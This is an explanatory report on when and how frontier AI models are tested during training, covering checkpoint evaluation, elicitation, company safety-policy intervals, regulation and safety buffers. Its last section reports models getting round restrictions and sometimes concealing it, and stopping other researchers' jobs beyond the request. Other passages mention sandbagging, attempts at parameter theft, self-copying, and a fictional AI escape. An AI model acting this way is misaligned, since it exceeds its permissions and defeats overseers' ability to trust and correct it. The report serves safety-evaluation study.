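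Even identical reinforcement learning would understate the finished model. Early in this stage, Shen and colleagues found that the score followed

R(C) = R_ref + B (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref),

where C is reinforcement learning compute and R_ref is the score at a reference amount C_ref. Each tenfold increase in C adds B points. Models with more pretraining had a higher R_ref and also a larger B, so the gap between a halfway checkpoint and the finished model widens as both practise.

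In the same study, pretraining loss predicted the score after reinforcement learning well, so a company with records of earlier runs might be able to estimate that score without running reinforcement learning on every checkpoint. However, the evidence comes from models with at most a billion parameters, on chess and, in one further experiment, mathematics. The relationship also predicts performance only on a test that the company has already used to fit it.

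### The learning rate is still high

Each training step moves the parameters down the slope of the loss, and the learning rate sets how far. Each estimate of the slope is noisy because it comes from a single batch of text. Developers typically keep the learning rate high for much of the run so that the model learns quickly, then lower it towards the end, which they call decay or annealing.

*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a valley with a river along the bottom. A high learning rate carries the model downstream fast but also makes it bounce between the hillsides, which keeps its loss above the river. When the learning rate falls, the model settles towards the river and the loss drops sharply. Much of that drop comes from progress the model had already made.

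A single parameter is enough to show the effect. Let x be its distance from the valley floor, ½hx² the extra loss at that distance, and σ² the variance of the noise in the slope estimates. With a small learning rate η, the parameter ends up bouncing around with a variance of about ησ²/(2h). The average extra loss is therefore

½h × ησ²/(2h) = ησ²/4,

and cutting the learning rate to a tenth removes nine-tenths of it. Progress downstream is also proportional to η, which is why developers don't use a low rate from the start.

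Wen and colleagues present the valley as a conjecture, but they have some evidence for it. They measured the loss along a straight line between the parameters of two checkpoints. When both checkpoints came from the high-rate phase, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would if they lay on opposite sides of a valley. When both came from the decay phase, the loss fell steadily.

In an experiment described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on another open model family, the team trained versions of a model at four learning rates for 300 billion tokens, then lowered each rate to zero over another 50 billion. The higher rates had produced worse losses before the decay, but afterwards all four versions had almost the same loss. The earlier differences between the checkpoints therefore had little to do with what the models had learned. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*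 (2026) warns that scaling laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints give incorrect forecasts, because the models have had different amounts of decay.

The OLMo 2 team also reported scores before and after the final stage of training, which lowered the learning rate to zero and switched to better text:

| Model size | MMLU (exam questions) | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Average of ten tests |
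|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26.9 → 44.3 | 3.3 → 43.8 | 31.9 → 43.7 |
| 7 billion | 59.8 → 63.7 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 53.0 → 62.9 |
| 13 billion | 63.4 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 58.9 → 68.3 |
| 32 billion | 72.9 → 74.9 | 56.2 → 78.8 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

After four trillion tokens, the smallest model scored close to 25% on MMLU, the result expected from guessing. A brief final stage with new text and a lower learning rate raised its score to 44.3%. Some of the new text was chosen to improve mathematics, so the lower learning rate accounts for only part of the gain. A developer who tested the model only before the final stage would not have seen this gain.

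Llama 3's results are only weak evidence that large models are less affected. Annealing improved the 8-billion-parameter model by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, a harder set of contest problems, while the gains for the 405-billion-parameter model were negligible. Meta had included the two tests' own training questions in the text for those trials, and it concluded that its largest model didn't need them. But the large model's learning rate had been falling gradually throughout pretraining, from 8 × 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁷, so little of the reduction was left for the final stage. Halfway through that schedule, the rate was still about 50 times its final value, so the negligible gain is a poor guide to how a checkpoint from that point would have scored.

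*EvoLM* makes a cleaner comparison between models trained on the same number of tokens. One had completed its own training schedule, while the other was a checkpoint from the middle of a longer run. At 40 billion tokens, they averaged 49.38 and 49.06 on general language tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have seen almost no difference. But after the same brief fine-tuning, the completed model solved 17.96% of the easiest MATH problems within 16 attempts, and the checkpoint solved 9.38%.

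Yano, Kiyono and colleagues found in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) that the handicap can disappear after fine-tuning. When the learning rate never fell during pretraining, their 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models finished pretraining 1.7 and 0.8 points below the best alternative. After fine-tuning, they scored 0.3 and 1.1 points above the best alternative. Yano and colleagues searched a wide range of fine-tuning settings for each model, and they tested instruction following, exam knowledge and truthfulness rather than contest mathematics. Either difference might explain the conflict with *EvoLM*. If the settings explain it, our team would need to search for the ones that suit its checkpoint.

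Another option is to copy the model partway through the main run and lower the learning rate on the copy. Meta did this with a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model, using 40 billion tokens, to judge the value of new datasets. Branching regularly takes a lot of compute. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an Nvidia model trained on 25 trillion tokens, estimates that four branches could take about 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the pretraining compute.

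Nvidia instead averaged the parameters of recent checkpoints, which cancels out much of the bouncing with little extra computation. While the learning rate was constant, the averaged model scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint across 12 tests. The team picked the best of three averages each time, which slightly inflates the averaged model's advantage. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that averaging could match a model whose learning rate had been lowered.

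Averaging checkpoints also reduces noise. *MaP* (2025) shows that the scores of single checkpoints rise and fall sharply even late in training, so a jump between checkpoints may not be a new ability. Averaging four to eight checkpoints made the scores much steadier. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) recommends averaging mainly for observing a run. It recommends continuing training from the unaveraged checkpoint, because the advantage of averaging doesn't reliably last through later stages.

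None of these methods can show what a model will learn from text it hasn't seen yet, and developers often save their best material for the end of training. For *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), Tencent moved a substantial part of its instruction-following data into the stage when the learning rate falls.

### The right way to ask

Even after fine-tuning, a model's score depends on its prompt, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) estimates the effect of improving such factors by how much more training compute a model would have needed to reach the same score without the improvement. If an improved model trained with compute C matches an unimproved one trained with C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

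The figures come from other teams' published results. For example, Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so its gain on those tests was equivalent to using more than 20 times the training compute.

| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer, compared with before |
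|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Same |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.31% | Same |

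Most of the improvements Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They have little confidence in any single gain figure, since many are only lower limits and the comparisons between published models aren't always fair. Most gains are limited to a narrow set of tasks, whereas extra pretraining tends to help with nearly everything.

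A halfway checkpoint has used half of the run's pretraining compute, so the rest of the run can only double it. On a task where better elicitation improves results as much as multiplying training compute by 5 or 20 would, our team's choice of prompt and tools could matter more than the second half of pretraining.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the best-known case of researchers finding an ability after training. It means asking a model to work through a problem step by step, or showing it examples that do. Researchers described the technique in 2022, well over a year after GPT-3's release, and it requires no change to the model's parameters. A developer who had only asked for immediate answers would have underestimated how well the model could solve problems when it wrote out its steps. Testing the technique on a smaller model might not have revealed this, because it usually helps large models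 more.

Newer results also show large gains. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning training cut the necessary pretraining to a tenth, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 10. On the ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026, the better harness raised Astra's score at maximum effort by 36 points, though a gain in points can't be compared directly with Davidson's figures.

Security tests can be just as sensitive. In 2024 Google's Project Naptime used basic elicitation techniques to raise scores on one class of tests from 5% to 100%. A developer using the original set-up would have concluded that the models almost entirely lacked the ability.

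### Minutes, hours and weeks

Multiple-choice tests take almost no compute compared with training. For a test of 10,000 questions at 500 tokens each, the model processes 5 million tokens, and each token takes a third of the compute it would in training. For K2-Horizon's flagship, the whole test takes about 5% of the compute of one training step, and the full run has 450,000 steps. A developer could therefore test every checkpoint this way.

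Agent tests take longer because each action depends on the result of the previous one. A team can run hundreds of attempts side by side, but extra computers won't make a six-hour attempt finish in one hour. Someone also has to check the passes for cheating, as the K2 Team did, and check whether a broken tool or an unreadable response caused any of the failures.

Preparing the checkpoint may take longer than the test. OpenAI's training run for Astra lasted 90 to 120 days. If a team spent 13.3 days post-training a checkpoint from such a run, another 11–15% of the run would have passed before the agent test began. The team could pause the main run, but that would leave expensive chips idle.

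Trials with human participants, which can take weeks, measure whether people can do something harmful with the model's help that they couldn't do without it. A model's own test score can't establish this. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have. In the other study, 153 participants worked in a real laboratory, and AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a series of steps.

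A plan can be sound even if the person who wrote it lacks the skill to carry it out, so both results may be right. The laboratory trial could also have missed a moderate effect. With two equal groups, a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10% would have meant about four successes in one group and eight in the other, which could easily happen by chance. And the trial used models from mid-2025, which were out of date by the time CSIS wrote about it. A company can't repeat a trial like this for every checkpoint, so it has to rely on faster tests that are less informative about real harm.

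### Missing tests and tests that run out

Developers can test only for abilities that someone has thought of, and some failures appear only once people are using the model. Even when a test exists, its questions may be too hard or too easy. Shen and colleagues left the hardest of their five groups of chess puzzles out of their overall scores because the models rarely solved any. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so even a much better model could score only two points higher.

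Tests of long tasks are running out as well. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its test suite has very few tasks of 16 hours or more. If a suite had five such tasks and a model completed four, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to above 99%. The developer couldn't tell whether the model would usually fail at such work or almost always succeed, and would know even less about tasks that take a month.

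Adding long tasks is slow because timing them properly requires skilled people to do them. Twenty 40-hour tasks, each completed by one person, would require 800 hours of expert work. Models' time horizons have been growing quickly, so a new set of tasks may not stay hard enough for long.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### A lower bound

If a checkpoint completes a task without cheating or having seen the answer, it has the ability to do that task. Better prompts or tools may show that it can do more, so a test usually gives a lower bound on the checkpoint's abilities.

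A half-trained model's test score is usually a lower bound for the finished model too, as long as the model keeps what it has learned. In *EvoLM*, extra training on mathematical text gradually lowered scores on general tests, and mixing in some of the original text reduced the drop. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) examines a different exception, in which pretraining goes on so long that later fine-tuning works less well. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also make some rare solutions even rarer.

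A failed test doesn't set an upper bound on a model's ability. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", which means introducing protective measures before a model's measured ability reaches the level considered dangerous. Our team's buffer would have to cover the rest of pretraining, which doubles the compute, and better elicitation, which is perhaps equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much compute. If these factors simply multiplied, which nobody has established, the total would be 10 to 40. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured for frontier runs, training compute takes about two to three years to grow that much.

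## How often models are tested, and how much can change between tests

A buffer helps only if the developer tests again before the model's abilities improve by more than the buffer allows. Until then the developer relies on its last result, so a new ability can go unnoticed for as long as the interval between tests plus the time the tests take. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each began with a numerical interval and have since dropped it.

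### Anthropic's fourfold rule

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It planned to estimate effective compute by tracking measures such as the loss on a test set and working out how much compute its older methods would have needed to reach the same results.

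Anthropic expected mid-run tests to be awkward because a checkpoint has not yet had its later fine-tuning and can score below its real ability. It therefore committed to fine-tuning checkpoints before testing them. It also said it might test more dangerous models at every doubling, and promised to forecast each model's abilities internally before training began. If a test showed that a model had already passed the next danger level, staff would immediately lock down access to its parameters, and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

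After a year, the company reviewed its own record and listed the lapses it found in a public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The latest round of tests had finished three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic elicitation such as chain-of-thought prompting. The company judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk and that the three extra days had improved the tests.

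In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Preparing a checkpoint properly takes long enough that teams do have to trade one for the other. A quick test can miss an ability that a careful one would find, but testing only twice a year leaves more time for new abilities to appear unnoticed.

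Under the revised rule in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff first ran automated tests to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had assessed in full. A model qualified if its effective compute had risen at least fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Models that met either condition got a full assessment, which the company aimed to finish within about a month, and the others needed no further testing. Anthropic planned to use data related to the dangerous abilities, such as code and science, to track effective compute during pretraining, though it called the method an open research question. This simpler measurement would determine when to run the more demanding tests, but a narrow ability might barely affect it.

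Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026 as version 3.4, has no compute trigger. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and some internal ones as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, either from misaligned behaviour such as sabotage or from automating research.

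The 30-day period starts when the company makes its determination, which will be long after the model gains the ability if nobody looks for it. An internal model that had improved only at helping people make biological weapons wouldn't start the 30-day period, because that risk requires an analysis only on public release. These rules govern publication, and Anthropic is free to test much more often than it publishes. But outsiders can no longer tell from the policy how far a training run may go before someone tests the model.

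### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the rest

OpenAI started with a shorter interval. The December 2023 trial version of its Preparedness Framework called for tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute doubled (OpenAI, 2023).

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, contains no such number. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, quotes the framework's rule on when to test models. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance on earlier ones. For a model still in development, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to assess if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

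OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company means to release it. To apply them in time, OpenAI has to know that the model is Critical, but it tests for this in mid-development only if a forecast has already raised the possibility. The safeguards therefore depend on forecasts of when an ability will first appear, which are the least reliable kind.

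OpenAI was still applying this version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, although it had already begun a rewrite, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). By November, the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

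In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 3.0, the company says it may test models when a pretraining or post-training run ends. It does a full risk assessment before a new frontier model's first release, and repeats it for later versions that have meaningful new abilities.

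| Company | First interval | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times the effective compute, and every 3 months (2023) | 4 times or 6 months (2024); public reports every 3 to 6 months, with no compute trigger (2026) |
| OpenAI | 2 times the effective compute (2023) | Before release; a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times the effective compute, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | For example, at the end of a pretraining or post-training run (2025) |

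Some other companies still test at set times. The South Korean company Naver aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft runs a first set of tests during pretraining, after it and before release, and repeats them at least every six months. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, uses its scores at the end of a run to decide whether to set up a full programme of tests for dangerous abilities.

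Anthropic's reasons for giving up fixed numbers are sensible, because a rule that forces staff to rush tests can make the results worse. But with fixed numbers, outsiders could check whether a company had kept to them, and Anthropic could say that it had missed a deadline by three days.

### What the law requires before release

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company policies as a foundation for later laws in the European Union, California and New York. None of these laws sets an interval for testing during a training run, either in weeks or as a multiple of compute.

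Companies sign the EU's Code of Practice voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the passages that METR reproduces, signatories run lighter tests throughout a model's life at "appropriate trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. They carry out a full assessment at least before they place the model on the market, and update their report on their most capable models at least every six months. Since each company defines its own trigger points, one could run the lighter tests every two weeks and another only at the end of pretraining.

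California's SB 53 focuses on release. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The state could therefore learn of an internal model months before the public does, but the law doesn't require anyone to test a checkpoint.

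New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline for reporting serious incidents. Both laws let developers decide when to test models during training.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company interprets its duties under the first two sets of rules. Models in its scope undergo evaluations before deployment. Risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", including during development, but the framework doesn't specify how often.

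OpenAI has since proposed rules for the whole industry, which RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* summarises. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models crossed each new threshold of ability. OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, alongside other tests. A training system can calculate perplexity at every step, so a limit based on it would solve the problem of gaps between tests. But perplexity would be much less useful for showing what a model could do, because learning a rare skill hardly changes it. Even a hundredfold increase in compute lowers it only from 7.2 to 6.6 in the corrected Chinchilla formula.

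### METR's case for earlier tests

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues against treating release as the main moment for testing. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys happen before sale because those products mostly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company:

- Someone could steal the parameters and use the model without any of the developer's safeguards.
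- Employees could misuse it in secret.
- The model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and could do so even during training.

A test just before release comes too late for risks that arise earlier, such as theft. METR compares powerful models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which regulators require strict security long before anyone uses the finished product. It adds that training is harder to undo than release, since a company can withdraw a model from sale, but someone could still steal the parameters as long as they exist.

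METR therefore recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, avoid training models that their safeguards can't handle, and test earlier in development as well as before release. At a minimum, it says, they should test for dangerous abilities before letting staff use a model widely. It also calls for better security, monitoring of internal use, public disclosure and protection for whistleblowers.

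This argument holds even if abilities appear gradually. A model that improves steadily for three months is just as dangerous to leave unguarded if nobody tests it until the fourth. Astra was already running in the weeks before OpenAI settled on its Critical rating, which supports the point about internal use. Earlier tests are less accurate, though, so METR's proposal works best if a company secures its parameters according to what the finished model might be able to do, without waiting for tests of a checkpoint to confirm it.

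### The arithmetic of test intervals

Suppose a run lasts 100 days and uses compute at a constant rate. Four tests spaced at fourfold increases in compute, ending with the finished model, would fall near days 2, 6, 25 and 100. The first three come in the first month, when the model is probably still weaker than its predecessor, and the last interval is 75 days long. The intervals get longer because each fourfold increase takes three times as much compute as all the training before it.

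In practice, a company counts from the last model it tested. If a 100-day run will end at ten times that model's effective compute, it reaches the fourfold trigger on day 40, 40% of the way through. The run ends before reaching the next trigger, at 16 times. A company that kept strictly to the compute rule would therefore test once on day 40 and not again in the remaining 60 days.

More generally, if a run ends at R times the effective compute of the last tested model, and the rule requires a test at every k-fold rise, the share of the run that follows the last trigger is

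1 − kⁿ/R,

where n is the largest whole number for which kⁿ is no greater than R. When R is smaller than k, the rule triggers no test at all.

| Rule | Tests when the run ends at 10 times | Days left after the last test | Longest possible gap once the first test has come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 times | Days 20, 40 and 80 | 20 | 50 days |
| Every 4 times | Day 40 | 60 | 75 days |
| Every 6 times | Day 60 | 40 | 83 days |

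Although the sixfold rule is looser than the fourfold rule, it happens to leave a shorter gap here. Developers know roughly how large a run will be before it starts, so they could avoid such accidents by scheduling tests in advance, say every ten days.

A tenfold step is realistic, since Epoch AI's figures of 3.6-fold annual growth in compute and threefold annual gains from algorithms multiply to about 11. A company that kept to that pace by training one much larger model each year would reach the fourfold trigger about 37% of the way through each run.

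Anthropic's original rule required a test every three months, so at least one would have fallen within any 100-day training run. After Anthropic changed the interval to six months, a run of that length could begin and end between two tests. Even the three-month rule was only a partial remedy, because Anthropic intended it to track improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and staff might have run the tests on a model already on sale instead of the one in training.

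Real runs are about this long, including those for Astra and GPT-4.5. DeepSeek reported that pretraining its V3 model took 2.664 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which comes to 54 days. Meta described a 54-day stretch of Llama 3's pretraining, so the whole run lasted at least that long. These figures cover training from start to end, but not the smaller trial runs beforehand.

### How much could change in 75 days?

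METR's time horizon gives a rough way to convert days into ability. METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and readings for recent models are nearer four. If the doubling time is T, the horizon grows over t days by a factor of

2^(t/T).

If the doubling time T is four months, or 122 days, the length of tasks a model can complete grows by a factor of about 1.5 in 75 days. A model with a 50% success rate on four-hour tasks would reach the same rate on six-hour tasks. The factor is 1.3 at the older doubling time of seven months, and 1.8 if the doubling time is three months.

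| Run | Length | Last three-quarters of the run | Growth in time horizon at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54 days | 41 days | 1.3 times |
| Astra | 90–120 days | 68–90 days | 1.5–1.7 times |
| GPT-4.5 | 90–165 days | 68–124 days | 1.5–2.0 times |

On these figures, a company that tested at the quarter point would usually find the finished model somewhat better and seldom twice as good.

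But the trend comes from successive released models, and a single run can progress at a different speed. A company's best released model doesn't change for most of a year, while a model in training starts as random numbers and surpasses its predecessor within a few months. In the last 75 days of our 100-day run, compute rises fourfold. At Epoch AI's combined rate of about 11-fold a year, the frontier takes seven months to gain that much effective compute. If the time horizon depended only on effective compute, the run would make seven months of progress in those 75 days, and the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(7/4), or 3.4.

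That figure is probably too high. Part of the trend in time horizons comes from post-training and better software around the model, which a pretraining run doesn't include. Anson Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress including post-training is a factor of ten a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to about 4.6 months of progress, and the horizon grows 2.2 times. A simple reading of the trend gives a factor of 1.5, while allowing for the speed of a single run gives between 2 and 3.5. Nobody has published the time horizons of a frontier model's checkpoints, so we can't say which is closer.

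Abilities can change even faster during post-training. K2-Horizon's flagship model nearly doubled its Terminal-Bench score in two weeks, using far fewer tokens than in pretraining. A rule based on raw computing operations or months would not have triggered a test during those two weeks. A rule based on effective compute could have caught the change if staff had measured effective compute by performance on relevant tasks throughout post-training.

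An average over many tasks also hides differences between them. METR's tasks mostly involve software. Its measured time horizon could grow 1.5 times while one skill went from useless to reliable and several others didn't improve.

### What a safety buffer is for

A developer that tests at intervals will always learn of an ability somewhat late, so it can set its warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, with a sixfold buffer. The tests were meant to give a warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which the company expected real danger.

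In the worst case, a model scores just below the alarm threshold and passes. By the next test, its effective compute has risen fourfold, to two-thirds of the dangerous level, and it triggers the alarm. Its effective compute can still grow by a factor of 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous, and Anthropic intended that margin to let training continue while staff carried out the tests.

In our example, where the new run ends at ten times the last tested model, the second test falls on day 40 and the model reaches the dangerous level on day 60, which leaves 20 days to get a result. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment, so the model would have passed the dangerous level before the assessment was due. A company could avoid this by pausing the run when the test is triggered, but its chips would sit idle.

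To create the buffer, Anthropic designed its tests to err on the side of raising an alarm. For autonomous abilities, it proposed five tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and the alarm went off if it passed at least half of the tasks. A model with only a 10% chance of success per try would have a 65% chance of passing each task and about a three-in-four chance of setting off the alarm.

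This makes the alarm sensitive, but it doesn't show that the buffer is sixfold. That would require knowing how much more compute turns an occasional success into a dangerous ability. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2024 review that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It then dropped the number from its new policy because it judged that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support one. Published research supports that judgment, since the fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues, described earlier, predicted new abilities across a fourfold gap in compute at most, and only in some cases.

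Poor elicitation during a test can also use up most of a sixfold buffer before training goes any further. Davidson and colleagues found that better prompts and tools often improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold.

Companies have since built in a safety margin by requiring evidence that a model is below a threshold. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, if staff could not show that a model was well below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. An official could also limit further training to less than the usual fourfold step when a model was just below the threshold. OpenAI says that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Such a rule reflects uncertainty better than a fixed multiple does. But it takes effect only when someone assesses the model,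 so it can't replace a limit on how much further a model may be trained before the next assessment.

### Could a single run produce a dangerous system?

This arithmetic assumes that ability grows by modest factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the decisive change could come within one run. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they imagine a company, Galvanic, that runs its model, Sable, overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. That night, Sable works out how to pursue its own aims without its developers noticing. It later escapes, and humanity dies out. They offer the details as an illustration and don't claim to know how events would go.

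The more general argument behind the story is that engineers can practise only on systems too weak to overpower them. At some point they will build one that is strong enough, and their methods will have to work on it the first time, under conditions no earlier test reproduced.

Boaz Barak, who was working at OpenAI and teaching at Harvard, replied that this view is too binary. He expects ability to rise more continuously, so any change that comes with scale will show up in weaker forms first. Developers would learn from it and adjust their methods before the stakes became extreme.

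The testing intervals in company rules would not have required a test during Sable's night. If the night lasted 12 hours, Sable's work took 100,000 chip-days, about 1% of what Astra's training took. The story therefore requires a small amount of extra compute to produce an enormous gain. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the gain by giving Sable new techniques, including one that lets it make better use of many chips at once. Changes of method that needed little compute have produced big gains before, as K2-Horizon's fine-tuning did. But that gain was measurable on an ordinary test, and it took the model from fair to good at tasks it could already sometimes do.

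Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are a recent example supporting Barak's side. The best scores rose extremely fast between March and September 2026, but anyone who tested every new model saw the rise in progress, because one model had already reached 30% in July. Someone who looked only in March and September would have seen a jump from almost nothing. Different companies made these models, so their scores don't show how the ability developed during any one training run.

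Barak's reply therefore depends on how the developer trains and tests its models, as well as on how AI works. Weaker forms of an ability can serve as a warning only if somebody tests the models or checkpoints that have them. Research on checkpoints suggests that broad abilities build up from parts, which supports his reply, but a company that trains to ten times the scale of its last tested model and checks only once on the way will see very little of that build-up. His prediction would be much safer to rely on if developers increased scale in small steps and tested after each one.

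Frequent testing wouldn't settle the rest of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that ability grows smoothly and still hold that methods that control a weak system will fail on a strong one. On their view, smooth growth still reaches a point where those methods fail, and a developer who knows exactly when that happened still needs safeguards that work on the stronger system.

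## Cases of late discovery at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the checks added since

In 2026, four cases became public in which Anthropic or OpenAI learned something serious about a model after training had produced it. In two of them, staff were using the model before anyone noticed. Some of these discoveries concerned abilities, meaning what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Others concerned behaviour, meaning what a model does when it has a choice, such as getting round a restriction to finish a task. Developers find abilities by setting hard enough tasks, and behaviours by watching the model in situations like those it will encounter in use.

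### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be unusually capable because of early signs during training. Previously, staff could use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic kept the first usable version out of its coding agent Claude Code and similar tools for 24 hours, which it had never done before.

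During those 24 hours, a team ran about a dozen quick checks of the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. In one, another model tried to provoke it into misconduct. In others, the team replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own parameters. The team found no evidence of stable hidden goals, and the model went into wide internal use on 24 February 2026.

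Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. Some versions got round restrictions to finish a task, and in rare cases they tried to hide what they had done. When asked to stop a single test job, one version also stopped similar jobs belonging to other researchers. The 24-hour review had caught none of the most worrying behaviour.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the late discovery. The model that ran the automated audit had trouble simulating very long work sessions, where the worst incidents happened. Because only a small group had access, the model being audited was used for fewer kinds of task than it would be in normal use. The team also had a short deadline, so it concentrated on blatant failures.

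The incidents were also very rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code sessions. If a behaviour occurs once in a million sessions, a review of 10,000 sessions has a 1% chance of including a case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million sessions, far more than a small group can produce in a day.

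Anthropic had seen signs of this behaviour during training. It had other models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning, and the summaries showed this model getting round network restrictions in about 0.01% of training episodes to download data that made its task easier. The company was concerned but could not tell whether the behaviour would carry over to real work. It discovered late how serious the problem could become once the model had access to internal systems.

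Anthropic, by contrast, was looking for Mythos Preview's abilities when it found them. Claude Opus 4.6 had earlier turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a test built from the same flaws, though without some of the browser's usual defences. An outside tester found that it could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert over ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. Its score was still rising when it reached the token limit, so the result is a lower bound. But the gains were uneven. When biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, expert graders judged the results to be similar to those from earlier models.

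To measure the overall gain, Anthropic combined results from hundreds of benchmarks into a version of Epoch AI's capability index. It then fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores over time, one for the period before a chosen model and one for the period after. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first, depending on which of three recent models it chose. The estimate is uncertain because few benchmarks are still hard enough for a model at this level.

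Anthropic attributes the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers. It interviewed the researchers, who said they had made the advances without significant help from AI. It considers the details too sensitive to publish. This attribution counts against the idea that more compute alone produced the model. However, Anthropic was investigating whether AI had sped up its research, and its description of the training omits the amount of compute used. The advances may also have worked only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for some earlier inventions.

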